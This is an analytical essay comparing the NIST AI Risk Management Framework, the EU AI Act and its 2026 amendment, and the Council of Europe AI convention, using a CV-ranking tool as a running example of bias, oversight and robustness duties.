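NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", a definition it took from the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723. It treats robustness as a synonym for generalisability and places it under validity and reliability. It adds that a robust system should minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. NIST deals with attacks separately, under security and resilience. For the ranking tool, badly scanned CVs would therefore fall under validity and hidden keywords under security, whereas the European guidelines cover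 both with one requirement.

A "level of performance" can also be an average, which can hide poor results for applicants with unusual CVs. NIST suggests that accuracy measurements "may include" separate results for different segments of the data, so an organisation can follow the framework without publishing error rates for each group. NIST also warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict, as they did in adversarial training.

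### Three sources of bias

NIST deliberately chose the modest phrase "harmful bias managed". It notes that bias is not always negative and that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications. It also warns that managing harmful bias does not make a system fair. For example, a ranking tool could make equally accurate predictions for every group and still exclude blind applicants because its upload page does not work with a screen reader.

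NIST divides bias into three categories:

- **Systemic bias** comes from the practices of organisations and the wider society, and from data that reflect them. If a company rarely promoted people who had taken parental leave, its records will make them look like weaker employees, even if every entry is correct.
- **Computational and statistical bias** comes from systematic errors in data and algorithms, often because a sample is unrepresentative. The maker of the ranking tool had few past employees who studied abroad, so the tool learned little about such applicants.
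- **Human-cognitive bias** comes from how people interpret a system's output, fill in missing information or think about its purpose. A developer may assume that a career break shows a lack of commitment, or a recruiter may treat a low score as proof.

These kinds of bias can all occur without anyone being prejudiced. The categories are useful because their remedies differ. Collecting more CVs from the same company might reduce statistical bias, but the system would then reproduce the company's attitude to parental leave more precisely, and the extra data would not change how the recruiter reads a score.

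The categories can also overlap in one decision. NIST reports that in some tasks, such as perceptual judgements, the AI can amplify people's biases, making the joint decision more biased than one either would have made alone. In other arrangements, people and AI complement each other and perform better. An employer who tests the tool without the recruiter cannot tell which will happen.

### The ranking tool in the four functions

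The practical half of the framework consists of four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divides them into 19 categories and 72 narrower outcomes. Govern applies across the other three, and NIST expects most users to start with it and then move to map. After that, they can take the functions in any order and should repeat them throughout a system's life.

Under the govern function, the employer lists its AI systems, assigns responsibilities, trains staff and puts senior executives in charge of decisions about risk. It also needs plans for phasing out the tool and for a failure by the vendor. Buying the tool makes all of this harder, because the vendor may measure risk differently from the employer or not disclose its method. A sensible purchasing policy would therefore require the vendor to provide error rates for each group.

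In mapping, the employer studies the setting before deciding whether to go ahead. It documents what the tool is for, who will use it, which laws apply and whom it might affect. It records the tool's limits, such as countries missing from the training data. It then estimates the likelihood and size of each benefit and harm, drawing on past incidents and feedback from people outside the team. If the employer speaks to carers at this stage, it can learn about the problem with career breaks before buying anything. The employer may also find that it does not need AI for the job.

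Measure is the largest function, with 22 outcomes. The employer begins with the most significant risks, tests the tool under conditions similar to its own, and documents any risk it cannot measure. NIST wants experts other than the front-line developers to take part in regular assessments. Affected people should also have a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, which makes procedural fairness part of testing.

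The results need a human baseline. In an invented example, a tool that makes serious mistakes on 24 percent of unfamiliar CVs is an improvement if recruiters working alone make them on 35 percent, but is worse if they make them on 10 percent. NIST concedes that such baselines are difficult to establish, because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people.

Under manage, the employer decides whether to use the tool and what to do about each serious risk. NIST lists four kinds of response:

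| Response | Example for mistakes on unfamiliar CVs | Effect on the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate | A second recruiter reads these CVs without seeing the scores | Fewer wrong rejections, if the recruiter has time |
| Transfer | The contract makes the vendor pay for discrimination claims | None, unless the vendor improves the tool |
| Avoid | The employer does not use the tool | No wrong rejections by the tool, though recruiters make mistakes too |
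| Accept | The employer documents the risk and continues | None |

The table shows a weakness of managing risk from the organisation's point of view. Transferring or accepting a risk can be a sound business decision and still leave the applicant no better off. NIST also asks organisations to document the remaining risks to buyers and end users, but the end user is the recruiter, and the outcome does not mention applicants. Under another outcome, organisations should tell affected communities about incidents and errors, so applicants might learn about a mistake after it has happened.

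### Where human oversight and societal impact enter

NIST treats human oversight as a set of roles and procedures within the functions, not as one of the seven characteristics. Under the govern function, an organisation defines who does what when people work with AI and who oversees the system. Under map, it documents how people will use and oversee the output, makes sure operators are proficient, and assesses its oversight procedures. Under manage, it assigns responsibility for switching off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and plans for appeals and overrides.

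This has an advantage over a general requirement of oversight because the right arrangement depends on the system. NIST describes a range from fully autonomous to fully manual, and says software that improves video compression may need no human oversight. Software that ranks job applicants needs much more, and the employer has to specify what the recruiter should do, including whether she can reject the whole ranking or only move individual applicants.

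However, none of the 13 outcomes for evaluating a system's trustworthiness is about human oversight. The introduction to the measure function mentions metrics for how people and AI work together, but an employer who went through the outcomes one by one could test all seven characteristics without testing the recruiter. The assessment that the map function calls for might consist only of reading the recruiter's job description.

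NIST acknowledges that the evidence is incomplete. It calls for more research on how far people have the power and incentive to challenge an AI system, and suggests collecting data on how often they overrule it and why. For example, a recruiter may have the authority to overrule an AI system's ranking of candidates but an incentive not to, because their bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly.

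The framework does not list societal impact as a separate characteristic of trustworthy AI, but its definition of harm includes harm to communities, society, the environment and the planet. Organisations consider these effects in the Map function, when they examine a system's context and impacts, and assess the environmental impact of training a model in the Measure function. Advocacy groups, researchers and affected communities can inform this work, but the organisation makes the decisions.

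An organisation that assesses only its own system can miss effects that build up when many employers use the same ranking tool. Each employer might correctly find that the tool unfairly rejects only a few carers. The vendor knows how many employers use its tool and can more easily notice the combined effect, but has less reason to look for it.

### Trade-offs, risk tolerance and rights

NIST expects the characteristics to conflict. For instance, privacy techniques can reduce accuracy where data are sparse, which can affect fairness. If the vendor deleted all dates from CVs to protect applicants' privacy, this might make little difference to the 900 familiar CVs, but the dates may be the only evidence that a carer worked for ten years before her break.

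According to NIST, measurement can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. The resolution depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should reach it in a transparent and justifiable way. Similarly, the theorems on conflicting fairness measures prove that a choice between measures is necessary, but not which choice is right.

The framework also does not prescribe a level of risk tolerance, meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST advises organisations to follow existing laws and professional rules, and to define a reasonable tolerance where there are none.

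This definition suits a company that risks its own money better than it suits hiring, where the employer sets the tolerance and the applicants bear most of the risk. If the tool wrongly puts forty migrants and carers at the bottom of the list, the employer can probably still fill the post with a good candidate from the top. Two employers could tolerate error rates of 10 and 40 percent on unfamiliar CVs and both claim to follow the framework, though discrimination law might stop one of them.

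Under the framework, if a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage those risks. The organisation itself judges whether this rule applies, as in the European trade-off procedure.

The European expert group, however, derived its requirements from fundamental rights and exempted human dignity from balancing. NIST calls its framework "rights-preserving" and counts threats to civil liberties among the possible harms, but it does not derive its trustworthiness characteristics from a list of rights or exempt any right from balancing.

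This difference between the frameworks could decide whether the police force goes ahead with scoring residents for burglary. Under the US framework, the force would estimate the likelihood and severity of harm to residents and compare them with its risk tolerance. If only thirty families received unjustified visits and burglaries fell across the city, the risk might look acceptable. Under the European guidelines, those families could still appeal to their dignity, and the force could not answer them just by citing the number of burglaries prevented.

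The US Department of State addressed some of the same issues in a separate guide to managing AI risks in line with international human rights. In January 2025, NIST listed the guide on the framework's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework* (NIST, 2025). By June 2026, the page no longer mentioned it.

### Profiles and a standard for certification

A profile adapts the framework to a particular use, technology or sector. NIST gave a hiring profile as an example. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of the practice it wants, then plan how to close the gap. For example, an employer might write in its current profile that nobody logs the recruiter's overrides, and in its target profile that someone reviews them every month.

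On 26 July 2024 NIST released a generative AI profile that helps organisations identify the risks particular to that technology and proposes actions to manage them. The profile would apply to a ranking tool built on a language model. Such a tool might invent a qualification when summarising a CV, a mistake that a simple scoring formula cannot make.

Organisations can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an online reference page, describes the standard as the framework's certifiable complement. An outside auditor can check whether the employer assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks as the standard requires. The certificate covers the employer's management, so it does not show that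 the ranking tool is accurate or fair.

### The order to revise the framework

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, reproduces the part of the plan on free speech and American values, where the administration gives its reasons, in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration wanted to keep government policy from interfering with free expression and to ensure that the AI federal agencies buy reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas". It also recommended limiting federal contracts for advanced language models to developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias".

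These reasons concern what AI systems tell people, while the 2023 framework is mostly about how organisations manage those systems. The framework does not contain the terms "misinformation" or "climate change". It does mention diversity, equity and inclusion, mainly in a category under the govern function that prioritises them in managing AI risks, and in a list of experts who might help design a system. The administration could still argue that a standards agency should not advise companies on a politically contested staffing policy, particularly if government buyers then expect their suppliers to follow the advice.

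The effect of the revision depends on how broadly NIST interprets the order. NIST could reword only that category and the list of experts. A broader revision might also remove the advice on demographically diverse teams, the mention of equity in the description of fairness, and the outcome on environmental impact. A diverse team is useful in the hiring case because a colleague who once took three years off to care for a parent may be the first to ask how the tool treats career breaks. The order does not mention harmful bias, so NIST could leave the fairness characteristic largely as it is.

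The original framework puts its outcome on defining roles for human oversight in the same category as diversity, equity and inclusion. Even a narrow revision has to deal with this odd grouping, because deleting the whole category would also delete one of the framework's main provisions on oversight, unless NIST moved it elsewhere.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, welcomed the plan's support for research on understanding and controlling AI. But it objected to removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion and to climate change from the framework, arguing that this weakens the country's ability to lead on the societal challenges of AI. The objection is strongest if NIST also removes the provisions on environmental impact and diverse teams, because people could still measure a model's energy use if only the references were deleted.

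The outcome also matters to companies. In *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, the law firm McDermott Will & Emery drew attention to developers that had based their governance on the framework. A vendor whose contracts refer to version 1.0, for example, would have to decide whether to keep that version or adopt the new one.

NIST had planned to review the framework with formal input from the AI community by 2028. The Action Plan brought a revision forward and settled part of its content in advance. No revised text had appeared by autumn 2026. In August, NIST's *Executive Summary*, an online excerpt from the framework, still had the 2023 wording below a notice that a revised version was in progress. The agency's programme page, updated on 30 September, listed a new testing framework but no revision.

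According to the same page, an executive order of 29 September directed NIST to use the term "super intelligence" in its communications, and NIST now describes the programme's mission as strengthening trust in "super intelligence". The page uses the term for AI in general, including the agency's forty years of past research, so a future edition of the framework could change in name as well as content.

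### Infrastructure and testing

While revising the 2023 framework, NIST continued to build on it. On 7 April 2026 it proposed a profile for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, explain that the profile will use the framework's existing characteristics but address the stricter needs of these sectors. They want systems that resist attack throughout their life cycle, behave predictably and fail safely. They also call for graceful degradation, meaning that performance declines gradually under bad conditions instead of collapsing.

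One of their examples is a system that degrades in this way while alerting human supervisors to take further measures. This connects robustness to oversight more closely than a general instruction to keep a human in the loop, because the system has to leave supervisors enough time to act. If a power-grid controller failed within a second of raising the alarm, its supervisor could do almost nothing.

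None of the note's examples concerns fairness, although the profile is supposed to cover all seven characteristics. Fairness can matter a great deal in infrastructure. For example, a robust system might keep a city's grid stable during every shortage by cutting power to the same poor district each time, and engineers who tested only the grid's stability would not detect the problem.

NIST addresses the missing measurement methods in another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which it published on 7 August 2026 and opened for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes a four-stage method for turning an organisation's objectives into a tailored assessment, made up of "events" and "tools" that produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure.

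For the ranking tool, an event might be a trial in which recruiters assess the same CVs with and without the scores. This would provide the missing human baseline and show whether recruiters correct the tool's mistakes or repeat them. But tailored assessments make it harder to compare vendors' results, and an employer that left fairness out of its objectives might learn nothing about whether the tool is fair.

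In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The 2023 framework already called for monitoring after deployment, and the proof gives organisations another reason not to rely on a single security test before launch.

### Evidence on adoption and effect

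There is little independent evidence on how many organisations use the framework or whether it has improved their systems. The 240 contributors were interested in writing it, but they may not have gone on to apply it. NIST collects examples of use on its website, where organisations with good results are probably more likely to appear.

The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that NIST's draft profile on cybersecurity and AI builds on the framework. According to the *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), from the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts, no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule, although regulators' expectations on testing and governance overlap with it.

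In 2023 NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to evaluate it themselves. It listed nine expected benefits, including clearer documentation, better information sharing and a stronger culture of managing risk. All nine are changes inside organisations rather than reductions in harm to the people a system affects. NIST also warned that using the framework would not by itself create the right incentives.

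A more convincing evaluation would compare employers that adopted the framework with similar ones that did not, and measure how often each group wrongly rejected qualified migrants and carers. It would also have to record which parts each employer used, because two employers can both claim to follow the framework but share hardly any of its 72 outcomes.

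## How the EU AI Act turned the requirements into law

While the United States relied on voluntary adoption, the European Union made many of the 2019 requirements compulsory for certain AI systems. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It binds companies and public bodies in every member state, and foreign companies that sell into the EU. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for using a banned system, and up to €15 million or 3 percent for breaching most other duties.

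Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. For the CV-ranking tool, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the main duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so nobody has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems yet.

### The risk tiers

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for.

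| Tier | Examples | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Some social scoring, inferring workers' emotions | Nobody may sell or use the system for this |
| High-risk systems | Hiring, credit scoring, parts of medical devices | Requirements before sale and duties during use |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | People can tell that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output |
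| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost nothing specific, though voluntary codes exist |

A system can belong to both the high-risk and transparency tiers. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

Several prohibitions revive the red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann proposed for the 2019 guidelines, but with limits and exceptions. Article 5, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans social scoring only where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. Police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for abducted people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes, if national law allows it. The Act does not cover military AI, so research on autonomous weapons can continue.

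Article 5 bans assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The police force that wants to score residents for burglary would probably break this rule if it built the scores from arrest records, social media posts and household data, however many burglaries the scores prevented. The force could still use software to help officers assess a suspect's involvement in a crime if verifiable facts already linked that person to it.

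Forecasting crime by street rather than by person would avoid the ban, because it does not assess individuals. It also does not seem to be among the police uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Patrols and arrest records would still influence each other, but the Act's rules on such feedback would not apply.

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment. The exemption for systems that only perform a preparatory task would not cover the ranking tool, even though the recruiter makes the decision. The tool predicts people's performance at work, which is profiling, and systems that profile people are always high-risk if their use is on the list. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, contrasts a chatbot that answers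 employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. It advises companies to write down why they consider a system high-risk or not.

### What became of the seven requirements

The table follows the 2019 requirements into the rules for high-risk systems.

| Requirement of 2019 | What became a duty | Whose duty | What stayed open or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A design that people can oversee; competent overseers | Provider; deployer | How much time overseers get |
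| Technical robustness and safety | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | What level is appropriate |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality and data management, alongside existing privacy law | Mainly the provider | How representative is "sufficiently representative" |
| Transparency | Instructions and performance figures; notice to affected people | Provider; deployer | Publishing error rates for each group |
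| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for harmful bias; accessibility | Provider | The fairness measure; diverse teams; involving affected people |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty | Nobody | Nearly all of it |
| Accountability | Quality management, documentation and a check before sale | Mainly the provider | An outside audit, for most uses on the list |

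The provider of a hiring tool does its own check before the tool is sold. This resembles ALTAI, the 2020 self-assessment list, but the provider must keep its documentation for ten years and give it to the authorities on request, and it can be fined for false answers.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to consider how the requirements interact and to strike "an appropriate balance" in meeting them, which puts a short version of the 2019 trade-off procedure into law. The provider must also test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds that it set beforehand. A vendor therefore could not discover a 24 percent error rate on unfamiliar CVs and then declare 25 percent acceptable. But the vendor still chooses the measure, and the Act does not expressly require it to set a threshold for each group or to publish its thresholds.

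Article 13 comes closer to requiring error rates for each group, because the instructions for the deployer must include the system's performance on specific groups "when appropriate". Hiring seems a very clear case for including it, but the vendor makes that judgement first. Applicants do not receive the instructions, but they have a right to learn that the employer used a high-risk system. Under Article 86, those significantly affected by the resulting decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These rights give procedural fairness a firmer basis than any of the voluntary frameworks did.

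### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an official online edition of the Act, the design must enable overseers to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
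- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Overriding a ranking and stopping the tool are features that an inspector can try out. Awareness of automation bias is much harder to inspect, and the duty covers only awareness. A warning at the top of each ranking might satisfy it, even if the recruiter read the warning every morning and accepted every ranking. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds it difficult to define clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise the bias, and expects testing for compliance to be complex. (Experiments on whether people can resist automation bias come in the next section.)

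Human oversight is meant to reduce risks, particularly those that persist despite the other requirements. The recruiter therefore has the difficult job of catching mistakes that the vendor could not remove, which are likely to include the ones that are hardest to see. The 2019 guidelines called for more testing where human oversight was weaker. Article 14 ties oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require extra tests when the overseer is hurried.

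The recruiter's working conditions are the employer's responsibility. *Article 26*, in the same European Commission online edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include time, and if it does, an employer that gave its recruiter less than 29 seconds for each CV would be in breach. But the article sets no minimum time and lets deployers organise their own resources. According to IAPP, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, although a chart cannot show whether the recruiter knows how to question a score.

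Article 26 also requires employers to use the tool as its instructions describe, monitor it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. The logging rules do not mention overrides, however, so an employer could keep every required log and still be unable to tell how often the recruiter disagreed with the tool.

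The most specific oversight rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. Suppose a reviewer working alone wrongly confirms one false match in ten. Two reviewers whose mistakes were independent would both confirm only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer saw the first's answer and usually agreed, the rate would stay close to one in ten.

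The two people must make their checks separately, but a recital, an explanatory passage that is not itself binding, makes this requirement fairly light. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a data protection consultancy in Dresden, the two people may include the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log their checks automatically. The requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Police must still not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output, so some human judgement is required even without the second reviewer.

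### Biased data and feedback loops

Article 10 turns part of substantive fairness into rules about data. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also take account of where and in what setting the system will be used. A vendor that trained its tool on employees who had nearly all studied in one country would struggle to show that its data met these requirements for an employer with applicants from thirty countries.

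Providers must examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take measures against them. The link to discrimination law only partly helps migrants and carers, because EU law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin and sex, but not for career breaks. A carer would probably have to argue that penalising breaks disadvantages women. The article also doesn't specify a fairness measure, so a vendor can equalise false positive rates, predictive values or neither, and defend its choice.

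A vendor usually needs to know applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently. Data protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, along with health, religion and some other traits. The AI Act permits providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be insufficient. The vendor must also restrict access and reuse, record why it needed the data, share them with nobody else and delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.

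This partly resolves the privacy problem with Sagawa and colleagues' method of training for the worst-off group, which needs a group label for every example. The conditions have drawbacks, though. A vendor that deletes the labels after correcting the January version cannot repeat the same test in June, and the ban on sharing seems to keep the data from outside researchers. Sex and time spent caring are not special categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to those labels.

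The European Commission's *Article 15* links robustness and fairness most directly. It requires providers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It distinguishes resilience against errors and faults from resilience against attacks. The attacks it names include inputs designed to cause mistakes, which would cover adversarial examples and perhaps the keywords hidden in a CV, and attacks on training data. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become the inputs of later operations.

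The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* uses a hiring tool as an example of such a loop, in which retraining a biased tool on its own output can amplify the bias. In a hypothetical case, an employer hires 50 people a year, and migrants and carers make up a tenth of equally qualified applicants. About five of the 50 should come from this group, but the tool's mistakes reduce the number to two. If the vendor retrains the tool on the people hired, the next version learns from 48 familiar career histories and only two unfamiliar ones. The data don't show how well the wrongly rejected applicants would have done the job. The tool's measured accuracy may even rise, because its test data now contain fewer of the CVs it tends to misjudge.

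*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains why this is also a robustness problem. A feedback loop is one source of distribution shift, and here the model itself causes the shift. An engineer checking for changes in the incoming data and a lawyer checking whether fewer migrants get interviews would be monitoring the same process.

The feedback rule in Article 15 covers only systems that "continue to learn". A vendor would gain little by arguing that a tool it retrains in-house and re-releases every month is a series of fixed systems, because the bias checks under Article 10 apply especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs.

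The Act also answers Loi's question about when retraining produces a different tool. A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements or alters the tool's purpose. The provider must then reassess the system. Planned retraining can therefore continue without a new assessment, which is practical for vendors but makes the quality of the original plan very important.

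### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Under Article 27, some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They describe how, for how long and how often they will use it, whom it could affect and what specific harm it might do. They also describe the human oversight and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the national supervisory authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

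ALTAI recommended a similar assessment, but private companies rarely carried it out, and the Act doesn't require most of them to do so. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A city council that uses a tool to rank job applicants must therefore do an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same tool need not, even if it ranks ten times as many applicants. A bank has to assess its credit scoring system but not its hiring tool.

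*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the duty to carry out these assessments is a minimum, so national authorities may demand stricter scrutiny, whereas the Act fully harmonises providers' duties so that AI products can circulate freely. On this reading, a member state could correct some of the unevenness by requiring more of its public bodies. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the Act identifies and argue that AI can affect others.

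More fundamentally, no finding in the assessment automatically prevents the council from using the system. The council could complete the assessment by writing that carers faced a high risk of wrongful rejection and that a recruiter would check some of their CVs. Article 27 also does not require the council to consult carers, although UNESCO's Recommendation calls for citizens' involvement and external review. The supervisory authority does at least receive a document it can question.

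### Societal and environmental well-being

A recital to the Act lists all seven requirements from 2019, and Article 1 names democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among the interests the Act protects. But the requirements for high-risk systems include no article on societal and environmental well-being. That requirement is covered mainly in Article 95, under which the EU's AI Office and member states encourage voluntary codes of conduct. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act, these codes can cover the 2019 ethics guidelines and ways to assess and reduce AI's environmental impact. They can also cover diverse development teams and the participation of affected people.

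There are exceptions. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include serious harm to the environment. Systems intended to influence voters are high-risk. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties because of risks to society as a whole. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The bans on social scoring and on inferring emotions at work protect social relations as well as individuals.

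Providers of general-purpose models must document how much energy their models use, and the Commission has to request standards on the resource consumption of high-risk systems. *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, reports that the standards bodies had not yet delivered these standards, so the detailed documentation rules did not yet exist. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the list of companies' duties in this area "meager".

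None of these exceptions deals with recruiters who forget how to assess CVs or managers who lose their jobs to an interviewing system. The omission is understandable, because the law puts duties on individual providers and deployers, and one employer rarely causes a whole profession to lose a skill. But it leaves the requirement weakest where voluntary action is least likely to work, because an employer who paid to keep recruiters in practice would bear the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. In *The EU AI Act and the Wager on Trustworthy AI*, Bellogín, Grau and colleagues (2024) urge policymakers to focus on this requirement.

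### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, who had doubted that principles alone could make AI ethical, also criticised the move to law. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the EU oversimplified trust by treating trustworthiness as the acceptability of risks.

The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) summarises the EU's reasoning that regulating AI's risks should increase people's trust, which should lead them to use more AI. Laux and colleagues compared this reasoning with research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and concluded that it was uncertain whether the Act would produce trust. In an earlier version of their article, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) warned that people's trust might not match how trustworthy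 the systems are. For instance, people might trust a badly built benefits system because it was approved under the Act, or reject a good one because they distrust the ministry that runs it.

The final text of the Act supports their reading of high-risk systems. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce risks as far as technically feasible, until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment, and in practice the provider makes it first. The article also covers only risks that better design or information can reasonably reduce. Suppose the tool still made serious mistakes on 15 percent of unfamiliar CVs after every feasible improvement. The vendor could call the remaining risk acceptable and sell the tool as trustworthy, though an applicant might reasonably think it should not rank anyone.

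Deciding what level of risk is acceptable is especially hard when the risk is to people's rights. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) attribute the main difficulties of the EU's approach to its focus on risks to fundamental rights. Engineers can estimate how often a brake fails, but there is no agreed unit for the loss of dignity when software ranks a person by her cousin's arrests. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino examine how much risk management is enough under the 2021 proposal, a question that requires a value judgement as well as a measurement.

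The argument applies less well to the rest of the Act. The bans in Article 5 do not depend on whether a provider finds the risk acceptable, and an employer must tell applicants about the ranking tool even if it almost never makes mistakes. Unlike the voluntary US framework, the Act also lets an authority reject a provider's judgement. If a tool made serious mistakes on 40 percent of unfamiliar CVs, the authority could order the vendor to correct or withdraw it.

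If trustworthy AI means AI that meets a set of requirements, public distrust does not prove that the requirements are wrong. Laux and colleagues' prediction about trust is a separate, empirical claim, and nobody can test it properly before the high-risk rules apply. It is still plausible because, as Onora O'Neill argued, people need evidence they can use. Most of the evidence that the Act generates goes to deployers and authorities. A rejected applicant gets a notice and, if she asks, an explanation of her own case, but neither includes how often the tool is wrong about people like her.

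### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law binds the states that ratify it. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024, together with the EU and the United Kingdom.

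The convention covers much of the same ground as the 2019 requirements, including dignity, equality, privacy, reliability, transparency and oversight. States must also protect democratic processes from AI and provide remedies for human rights violations, which makes part of societal impact a general obligation, unlike in the AI Act. But the convention contains no list of high-risk uses, no technical requirements and no fines. It applies to public authorities and companies acting for them, while each state chooses how to address the risks from other companies. It would therefore apply directly to a city council's ranking tool, while the protection it gave a supermarket's applicants would depend on where they lived.

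### The amendment of July 2026

The EU changed the AI Act before most of it had taken effect. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
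|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and their safety components, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules mainly because two things were late: the technical standards that would show providers how to comply, and the national authorities that would supervise them. The lawmakers reasoned that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of support such as standards. Parliament and Council instead set fixed dates, which is safer for the people the rules protect because another delay in the standards would not automatically postpone the law.

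European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, and other civil society organisations opposed the Commission's proposal when it appeared in November 2025, seeing it as a rollback of protections under the name of simplification. They objected that people would remain exposed to systems that lawmakers had already recognised as high-risk, and that companies could escape public scrutiny if they no longer had to register systems for which they claimed an exemption. Under the final text, companies must still register these systems but provide less information.

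Late standards were an obstacle for small vendors, which can't easily work out what "appropriate" robustness means. But the delay also lets another sixteen months of products qualify for an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. One sale before the start date is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. A vendor could therefore sell its ranking tool to one employer in November 2027 and go on selling the same version to others for years without meeting the requirements. The vendor would then have a reason not to redesign the tool, even if it treated carers badly.

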